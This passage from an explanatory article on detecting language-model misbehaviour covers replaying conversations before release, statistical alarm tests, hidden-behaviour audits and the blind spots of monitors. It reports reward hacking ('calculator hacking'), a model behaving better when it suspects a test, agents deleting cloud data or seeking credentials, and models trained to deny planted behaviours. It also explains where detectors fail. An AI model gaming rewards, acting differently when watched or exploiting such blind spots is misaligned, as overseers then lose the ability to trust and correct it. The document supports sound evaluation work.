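3. Search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and have a judge model count the answers that show it. The resulting rate is the forecast.
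5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real traffic and compare the rates.

The study tracked 20 categories of model behaviour. Eleven cover unsafe responses on subjects such as hate, violence and self-harm, and most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with one of OpenAI's usual release tests, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. That test covers nine of the categories, so three successive releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were on extremism. Its unsafe rate there was zero for every model, so it couldn't predict a change. Over all 27 comparisons the gap was narrower,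 with replay correct in 20 and the usual test in 16.

The forecasts were also reasonably close to the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

A baseline that assumes nothing will change is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a provider doesn't know before release which categories those will be. The researchers fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and they revised even these after the model's release.

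OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, or 0.0005%. Williams and colleagues put the limit for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour higher, at about 0.003% for their search of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. They assumed, but didn't test, that their search would find anything that appeared ten times.

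### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, which is learning to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the four releases.

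Calculator hacking is now one of the 20 categories, so counting it is a specification-based check. Only the search in step 3 needed no prior category. An automated audit searches the replayed answers for unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and someone writes a grading prompt only after the audit has found one. Williams and colleagues report that this audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Because the behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, finding it required running the old requests through the new model rather than just reading GPT-5's traffic.

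The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the habit, which was fairly common, and they call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. The audit also looks only for misalignment, which is itself a broad specification. The goblin habit was growing over the same period but doesn't appear among the findings, presumably because few people would class mentioning goblins as misalignment. A paired word count on the same replayed answers might have caught it.

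Even after OpenAI had a category for calculator hacking, it had trouble forecasting how often it would happen. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high and the study's largest error for that model. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the mix of requests were unchanged, so any large gap between the replay and real traffic had to come from the way they ran the replay. That turned out to explain most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay's software and the product's, which they have since fixed.

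### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built this collection of a million conversations by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the results with the company's real traffic.

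Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent traffic, but still informative. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, although the conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

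The biggest loss was in agentic behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task. Errors in the six agentic categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. In 3% of the sample, the user's only message was a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Some categories depend on the reasoning by definition. For example, OpenAI counts a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not true.

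Sheahan and Carroll also tried replay without the list of categories. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the replay ranking was almost identical to Petri's, with a correlation of 0.97. An open question can therefore produce a consistent ranking, but a ranking doesn't show what is new about a model. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

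### Checking results as they arrive

A provider may want to check the results before a million answers have been replayed. But if it runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every batch and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises with each test. After 20 evenly spaced tests, each using all the data so far, that chance is about 25%.

Testing many categories at once also makes false alarms more likely. Pope and colleagues limited this by correcting for the number of proposals they tested. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported that disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% threshold without such a correction, so either change could be a false alarm.

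*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem of repeated looks with a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that two versions of a model behave differently.

1. Send the same prompt to both versions.
2. Score each answer from 0 to 1 with a scoring function, such as a program that rates toxicity (rude or hateful language).
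3. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, trained only on the results of earlier prompts. Its outputs determine the bet.
4. Multiply the bettor's money by the factor below.
5. Raise an alarm if the money reaches $20. Otherwise, retrain the network and go on to the next prompt.

factor = (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / e^ε

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest difference the tester will accept. If it is zero, any difference in the scores counts. When the versions differ by no more than the tolerance, the factor averages at most 1, so the bettor can't expect a profit. If the money reached $20 more than one time in 20, the bettor could make a profit on average by stopping there. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results.

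Suppose each bet gains 10% when it is right and loses 10% when it is wrong. If the versions are alike, the bettor is right half the time and slowly loses money. If the new version gets the higher score on 70% of prompts and the network has learned to bet on this, the bettor's money typically reaches $20 after about 85 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.01, this takes about 120 prompts.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small open models after removing their safety training to varying degrees. For Llama 3, it detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. The researchers also trained Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity. One version, trained on tasks that included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

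The test still needs some specification. The tester must choose what to score, but doesn't have to say how the scores might change. For instance, the network could learn to bet on a rise in extremely toxic answers even if average toxicity stayed the same, but a toxicity score wouldn't help detect goblins. Richter and colleagues also say the test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. They used prepared prompts, but replayed conversations would work the same way.

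### Where replay breaks

Replay usually stops after one answer because the user's next message was a reply to the old version. If the old version wrote code and the new one responds with a question, the recorded reply no longer fits. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. Some habits, such as ChatGPT's repeated offers to continue, may still appear only in longer exchanges.

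People may also start asking for different things when a new version can do more. This effect was fairly small across the GPT-5 releases, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it will stay small after a large change in capability. They suggest using the most recent conversations available, since rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models.

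Agents' work is harder to replay because it can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites they used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, records of other tool calls, and read-only versions of network services.

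To test the simulator, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. Replays of later models were less convincing, at about 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for GPT-6 Astra.

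OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff, limited to tasks whose files and conversation the company could restore. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Flags for searching for credentials became more common, even though the total fell.

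Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but this filter would miss any suspicion that wasn't written down. The problem seems smaller in ordinary chat, where GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests and 5.4% of real ones.

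Privacy limits which conversations a provider can replay. The ChatGPT study excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI also can't replay business conversations that it has agreed not to keep. For technical reasons, the study left out conversations with attached files, so it could have missed a fault that appears only when someone uploads a spreadsheet.

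## False alarms, misses and how both are measured

A provider that replays a million conversations can't read all the answers, so it needs a detector to choose which ones people see. Suppose 10 of the conversations are bad, and the detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 bad conversations and about 10,000 of the other 999,990. Reviewers then have about 10,009 alarms to read, of which 9 are true. At two minutes each, reading them would take one person more than eight working weeks.

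The detector's precision is only 0.09%, mainly because bad conversations are so rare:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 10 of a million conversations are bad, and a detector catches 9 of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. For half its alarms to be true, it could raise only 9 false alarms among the 999,990 normal conversations. That requires a false-alarm rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 1,100 times lower than 1%. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 10 would still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

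An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then the detector misses more bad conversations. If the scores of normal and bad conversations follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in this example has an AUC of about 0.995. Raising its threshold until half its alarms are true would cut its detection rate from 90% to about 14%, or one or two of the 10 bad conversations.

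More common faults are easier to find, but most alarms can still be false. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's calculator hacking at 35.2 cases per 100,000 answers. In a million answers, the same detector would catch 317 of the 352 cases, but only about 3% of its alarms would be true.

### The experience of network security

Axelsson (2000) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of its alarms would be true.

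Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so drew on research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. By that standard, even 9 false alarms in a million may be too many. The published results for anomaly detectors, all from a single study, showed false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than Axelsson's target. Some detectors built to recognise known attacks came close to the target.

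In 2010, working networks still rarely used anomaly detection based on machine learning, despite a great deal of research. Sommer and Paxson (2010) gave several reasons in *Outside the Closed World*. Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble known examples than at finding things that resemble none. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage. An alert shows that traffic is unusual, but not what that means for the people running the network. Normal traffic also varies enormously. Researchers had little realistic public data for testing, and attackers could adapt to a detector.

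With language models, false alarms still waste time because people have to read them. Normal behaviour also varies widely, since people ask chatbots for almost anything, and one of Chen and colleagues' detectors flagged up to 92% of harmless responses from collections it hadn't seen. Outside researchers still lack realistic data, although providers have plenty of their own.

Other difficulties have eased. A judge model can describe an oddity, which gives reviewers something to act on. A provider can also send identical requests to two versions of a model, whereas a network's defenders can't have users repeat yesterday's activity. A model's habit usually recurs across many conversations, so a comparison can pool the evidence. Axelsson, by contrast, assumed that each intrusion affected only one event, but acknowledged that this was less realistic for someone using a stolen identity over a longer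 period.

Adaptation is a problem for only some faults. Nobody was trying to hide the goblin habit, but spammers may vary their prompts to avoid detection, and a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

### Testing the same endpoint every hour

A canary prompt sent every hour produces 8,760 tests a year. At the 1% significance level, about 88 will raise an alarm even if the endpoint never changes. If successive tests share some of their data, the average is still about 88, but the alarms tend to come in bursts.

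Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years. Testing each endpoint hourly at the 1% level would have produced about 3,750 false alarms in that time. Their much stricter rule produced 37 alarms in total.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that risk to 5% over a year of 8,760 tests, the tester would set the threshold for each test at 5% / 8,760, or about 6 in a million. This stricter threshold lowers the detection rate. If the test statistic follows a bell curve and a change shifts it by four standard deviations, a single test has a 95% chance of detecting the change at the 1% level, but only a 35% chance at the corrected level.

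With small samples, the corrected test may be unable to raise an alarm. The main tests of log-probability tracking compared ten answers from each period. Twenty answers can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and swapping the groups gives the same statistic, so the smallest possible p-value is about 11 in a million. That is above the corrected threshold, so the test could never raise an alarm, even if the provider replaced the whole model.

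A remedy with a smaller drawback is to repeat the test on fresh answers after each alarm and report a change only if both tests detect it. In the same example, this cuts false alarms from 88 a year to about one, while the detection rate falls only from 95% to 91%. However, repeating the test would miss a change that the provider reversed before the second test. Richter and colleagues' betting test avoids the build-up of false alarms without a repeat test, because its 5% limit on false alarms holds however often the tester checks.

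### Testing many ideas at once

Even a single search for unexpected behaviour involves many tests. Statisticians measure the resulting false alarms by the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. Pope and colleagues held this rate to 5%.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this rate at Google DeepMind. They tried several methods in which a language model investigates another model and reports patterns in its behaviour, relying on its own judgement instead of a statistical test. The questions were fairly narrow, such as which dishes a model writes longer recipes for in French than in English, or when an image generator favours cats of a certain colour.

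No list of correct answers existed, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each finding with 100 new queries. They estimated the false discovery rate from the overall distribution of p-values, because a fixed cutoff would have rejected some small but real effects. The estimates ranged from 40% to 95%, depending on the method.

Their first remedy was to spend half the queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them. It expresses the evidence for each pattern as an e-value, which averages at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. An e-value is much like the imaginary bettor's money in Richter and colleagues' test. The method ranks the patterns by e-value and keeps the top k, where k is the largest number that satisfies:

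k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1 / α

K is the maximum number of patterns the search may propose, and α is the acceptable false discovery rate. If K is 20 and α is 10%, a lone finding needs an e-value of at least 200, but if ten patterns have strong evidence, each needs an e-value of only 20. One conversion the method allows is e-value = 0.5 / √(p-value), under which a lone finding would need a p-value of about 6 in a million.

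This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but it also cut true findings by an average of 36% for the same number of queries. Some of the loss probably came from having to choose K, the number of patterns the search allows for, in advance. If a search allows for 20 patterns but proposes only five, each needs four times as much evidence as it would if K were five.

Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which sets its evidence threshold according to the number of patterns it actually tests. To keep its guarantee, the standard version withholds the target model's answers from the component that chooses the next pattern, giving it only a rough indication of how strong the evidence for each pattern is. At the same 10% target, DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods.

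### Real differences that do no harm

These corrections limit false alarms, where the reported difference doesn't exist, but an alarm can also report a real but unimportant difference. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Chutes that altered the tokens but not their probabilities. They think it was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

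Collecting more data makes harmless differences easier to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of answers with a bulleted list from 20.0% to 20.2%. With 1,000 answers from each version, a test would almost certainly miss the change. With a million from each, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about four times in 10,000, so a test would probably flag it.

An operator can ignore differences below a minimum size, but a small difference may still matter. If the share of answers telling people to stop taking a prescribed medicine rose from zero to 0.2%, someone should investigate immediately.

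It would therefore help to report two kinds of precision: the share of alarms where the difference appears again in new data, and the share that reviewers want to act on. If the first is 80% and the second is 10%, the statistics work reasonably well, but the 10% is a better guide to whether the system is worth the reviewers' time. Madras and colleagues measured only the first kind. The second depends on who does the reviewing, since people disagree about which differences need action.

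### What the published results measure

| Method | Reported result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (Tamkin and colleagues) | 94% of artificial transcripts in the right category | Whether an analyst would notice a strange cluster |
| Comparing groups (Zhong and colleagues) | First confirmed case at rank 1 to 4 | How many kinds of misbehaviour reviewers would miss |
| Describing differences (Pope and colleagues) | Expected share of false findings held to 5% | Real differences that the search never proposed |
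| Scoring single responses (Chen and colleagues) | AUC of 0.91; 62% detected at 5% false alarms | Precision when faults are rare |
| Scoring agents' runs (Solomon and colleagues) | 77% of faulty runs caught, with 27% false alarms | Precision when faults are rare |
| Judge with broad instructions (OpenAI) | About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs | Precision and misses |
| Users' reactions (Sheahan) | F1 on a test set with extra problem cases | False-alarm rate in live traffic |
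| Canary prompts (Chauvin and colleagues) | AUC of 0.915 on altered models; 37 suspected changes at live services | How many of the 37 were real |
| Replay (Williams and colleagues) | Right direction for 12 of 13 large changes | How often the search misses a new kind of fault |

These results are not directly comparable because the studies count different things, from single actions to whole services, and define success differently. Chen and colleagues' detector had to flag unsafe responses, while Zhong and colleagues counted actions that matched a fixed rule.

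The faults also differ in how common they are. If 10 responses in a million were bad, Chen and colleagues' best detector would catch about six at that threshold and raise about 50,000 false alarms. If the misbehaviour in Zhong and colleagues' study had been that rare, reviewers would have had to read far more actions to find it, even within the right group. AUC doesn't depend on how common faults are, but it covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many alarms to review.

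Zhong and colleagues deliberately don't report precision or recall (another name for the detection rate), because they designed Hodoscope to suggest candidates for people to examine, not to label behaviour as good or bad. That is reasonable, but a company choosing between methods still needs to know what its reviewers would get for their time. A common measure might be:

confirmed finds per reviewer hour = alarms read per hour × share of alarms confirmed

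In the opening example, a reviewer who read 30 alarms an hour would confirm one bad conversation about every 37 hours. A less accurate detector could do better on this measure if its alarms came with explanations that let people check them faster.

A fair comparison would use the same traffic for every method and give the results to reviewers who didn't know what the traffic contained. It would count distinct faults, so 100 examples of the goblin fault would count as one find. None of the studies in the table reports this measure, although Zhong and colleagues come close by giving the time they spent on each case.

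Ranking methods by faults found per hour would still favour those that quickly find a few obvious faults and miss everything else, so a comparison also needs some estimate of how many faults each method misses.

### Planting faults to measure misses

Reading a random sample of the conversations that a detector passed can reveal misses, but it is unlikely to find rare ones. In the opening example, one bad conversation is left among about 990,000, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. A reader who found nothing could conclude only that probably no more than about 0.3% of the unread conversations, or nearly 3,000, were bad.

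Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. This should help with known risks, but it requires some idea of where to look. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found nothing new, but without a measured miss rate, it's hard to tell whether the model behaved well or the audit was too weak.

Organisers can measure misses more directly by hiding known incidents and counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. The hidden incidents can be real past ones, as long as the reviewers don't know about them. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave in a particular way and ask someone else to work out how.

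Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a fairly large scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The team then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods.

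An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the most effective extra tool. That tool used another model to write varied pieces of raw text, which the target model continued without the usual chat format.

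Some tools made the agent worse. One altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Giving the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, the tool that tests models in invented scenarios, reduced success to 30.9%. The summaries did help with some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without. But for a behaviour involving animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37.

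The agent also misread evidence that its tools had found. One model became increasingly peppy over the course of a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A test of misses therefore has to include whoever interprets the alarms, because a reviewer can misinterpret what the detector finds.

Sheshadri and colleagues were lenient about false alarms, since a run could succeed even if nine out of ten guesses were wrong. Madras and colleagues, who adapted some of their methods from AuditBench, found that every method they tried without statistical testing had a false discovery rate of at least about 40%.

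Earlier exercises had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective in a model that Marks and colleagues built for a 2025 test. In another 2025 exercise, run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a small amount of extra training on a fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. The method worked in controlled tests, but the researchers say it still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

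### Why planted faults may be too easy

Success on planted faults may overstate how well a method finds natural ones. The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that emerges from ordinary training may leave more diffuse traces.

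The investigator also knew that every model had a planted behaviour to find. People monitoring a deployed model don't know whether there is anything to find, and most of what they read is normal. Someone also had to think of and describe each planted behaviour, whereas unsupervised monitoring is meant to catch faults nobody has thought of.

Some features of AuditBench make the task harder than real monitoring. Its models had learned to deny their behaviour, while ChatGPT mentioned goblins openly. The investigator might also have found a genuine quirk of Llama 3.3, which would have counted as a wrong guess. AuditBench tests investigators who choose their own questions, so its success rates don't directly apply to methods that read existing traffic.

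Running two detection methods on the same traffic can give a rough estimate of misses without planting faults. Suppose one method finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second method found half of the first one's faults, so if it also finds half of all faults, there are about 30 in total. Together the two methods found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. The calculation assumes that a fault missed by one method is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Johnston and colleagues found that different detectors tended to fail on the same tasks. If that is true of these two methods, the real number of missed faults would be higher than the estimate.

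## Blind spots compared with those of written rules

Some faults escape every method that relies on comparison, however much traffic it covers, and a written rule can easily catch some of these. Rules miss other faults, often ones that comparison detects well.

### Faults that comparison can't reveal

A comparison can't reveal behaviour that the baseline shares. Rival companies' models are a convenient baseline, but they share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

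More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. A customer who used one as the baseline for the other would have learned almost nothing about the errors they shared.

Other studies have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with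 a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, so this blind spot may be growing.

Random guessing is a lenient standard for these results, because some wrong answers are tempting to people as well as models. That matters for explaining why the models' errors overlap, but not for monitoring, because comparing two models won't reveal an error they both make, whatever the cause.

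A different baseline, such as human judgement, can sometimes reveal a fault that all the models share. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 widely used models on personal advice and compared their answers with people's judgements. The models too often sided with users whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. When users described problematic actions, an average of 47% of the responses that took a clear position endorsed the action. Comparing the models only with one another could have shown which flattered users most, but not that they all did so.

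Slow drift is hard to detect if the baseline moves along with the behaviour, as when someone compares how often each GPT model mentions goblins only with the rate for its predecessor. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of answers and its rate grows by a twentieth every week, reaching about 12.6% after a year. A monitor that compares 1,000 answers from each week with 1,000 from the week before never has more than about a 7% chance of raising an alarm in a given week, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. If it compared each week with the first one instead, it would have about a 97% chance of detecting the increase after six months.

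Keeping an old baseline alongside the recent one therefore helps, but changes in users' interests will cause more false alarms unless the comparison uses fixed prompts or replayed conversations.

Any method that compares rates has trouble detecting single events. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database once in the million runs after an update and never in the million runs before it. Even if both versions were equally prone to this, the one deletion would have a 50% chance of falling after the update. It would take six deletions, all after the update, to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster in Hodoscope. An outlier detector or a judge model could flag that run, but probably along with many false alarms.

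Some harm leaves no trace in the transcript. Tamkin and colleagues point out that Clio can't show what people do with Claude's answers, and that it may miss misuse spread across several models. They also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. A written rule applied to the same transcript has the same limits. If a chatbot gives someone a convincing but wrong dose for a medicine, a reviewer would need medical knowledge to spot the error and information from outside the conversation to learn of any injury.

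### Why no detector works on everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a related limit in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Any detector that looks at one example at a time and decides whether it came from the normal source does no better than guessing on some anomalies. The same argument can be applied to detectors that check a model's responses one at a time.

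1. The detector reduces each response to a score.
2. Different responses can get the same score.
3. A faulty model could therefore produce every score exactly as often as the normal model does, but with different responses behind the scores.
4. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the detector flags the same share of both models' responses. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, and its AUC is 0.5.

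Suppose a model, when asked for a creature beginning with G, answers "goblin", "griffin", "gnome" or "giant" with a probability of 25% each. A faulty version always answers "goblin". A detector that scores each answer by its probability under the normal model gives every answer from either version a score of 25%, so it can't tell the versions apart.

Comparing 20 answers from each version would reveal this fault immediately, and the proof doesn't cover tests on whole groups. But those tests have a similar weakness if they work from summaries, because no test on the summaries can separate two groups of transcripts that produce the same mix of summaries, however many transcripts the operator collects.

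Zhang and colleagues also showed that perfect detection is impossible when the normal model sometimes produces the same responses as the faulty one. For example, if a normal model occasionally writes "little goblin" in an answer about plumbing, a detector that flags every such answer will raise some false alarms, and one that flags none will miss the faulty model's habit.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that if anomalies may be of any kind, no learning method can always approach the best possible performance, however much normal data it learns from. This is partly because some anomalies would overlap with normal data. Even without overlap, such learning can be impossible under some fairly mild conditions. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), adapts the theory to commonly used performance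 measures.

The proofs cover every conceivable anomaly, including ones contrived to fool the detector. Real faults may be much easier to detect. Fang and colleagues identify conditions under which learning is possible. For images, it can work when anomalies differ clearly from normal images in both subject and style. They advise designing different methods for different situations rather than expecting "a universally working algorithm". Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers need to specify which anomalies they want to detect before they can say which detector is better.

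### Assumptions hidden in each step

Every unsupervised method detects some anomalies more readily than others. Its designers' choices determine which ones, so those choices act as a specification even if the designers never wrote it down.

One such choice is the embedding. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, gives the example of a detector that learns from ordinary photographs of birds and then must find birds with unusually long beaks. An embedding that recorded only beak length would work best, but nobody knows in advance that beaks will matter. An embedding that also records species, pose and background is more likely to include the important feature, but it brings back the problem of high dimensions.

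In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) calculated the size of this effect in a simplified model based on bell curves. The gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features. If the gap is 40 percentage points with 10 features, it falls to about 4 points with 1,000. Reiss and colleagues expect the principle to hold for more complicated data but haven't shown that it does. Using labelled anomalies can get around the problem, but it makes the method supervised.

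*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that removing the irrelevant features isn't enough. Many detectors treat responses in sparse regions of the embedding as anomalous, but how sparse a region is depends on how the embedding scales each feature. Suppose 10% of responses have a value between 0 and 1 on some feature, and another 10% have a value between 1 and 2. The two ranges are equally dense. An embedding that stretched the second range to ten times its length would cut its density to a tenth, so the responses in it would look more anomalous even though they hadn't changed. Choosing a suitable scale requires some prior idea of what the anomalies look like.

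Hodoscope's summaries leave out file names and the contents of successful results, so an agent that reads an ordinary program and one that reads the benchmark's answers may both get the summary "read lines from a source file". The map would then show no difference between them.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether there is an anomaly to report. Earlier research found language models strikingly alike in their open-ended writing, using responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline. But any two answers to the same question are likely to resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions do. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the reported similarity to the shared prompt, though some remained after they allowed for this.

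Hidden specifications are harder to check than written ones because nobody deliberately wrote them. An operator can partly compensate by running the same method with different settings. For example, the operator could use one prompt to summarise the purpose of each action and another to summarise anything odd in its wording or contents. A fault left out of the first summary might appear in the second.

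### What written rules catch and miss

A specification-based check has explicit assumptions. A hard rule against deleting a production database needs no baseline, and it can raise an alarm the first time an agent tries, even if every other model does the same thing. The alarm is also easy to interpret because it includes the rule and the command that broke it. However, someone has to think of the rule first and turn it into a working check. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy in 2025, but OpenAI still released a sycophantic GPT-4o update because no release evaluation tested for sycophancy.

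Computer security has long faced similar trade-offs. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, described a monitor for programs that run with special powers on a computer. Security staff at the time mostly looked for known attacks, so they had to know about a weakness before they could detect its use. Ko's monitor instead compared each program's behaviour with a written description of what the program was supposed to do, and reported any departure. This can catch an unknown attack, as long as the attack makes the program do something outside its description.

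A list of permitted behaviour could work for an AI agent with a narrow job, such as one that may read three folders and send email only to colleagues. It's hard to imagine an equivalent list for a public chatbot, because almost any sentence is acceptable in some conversation.

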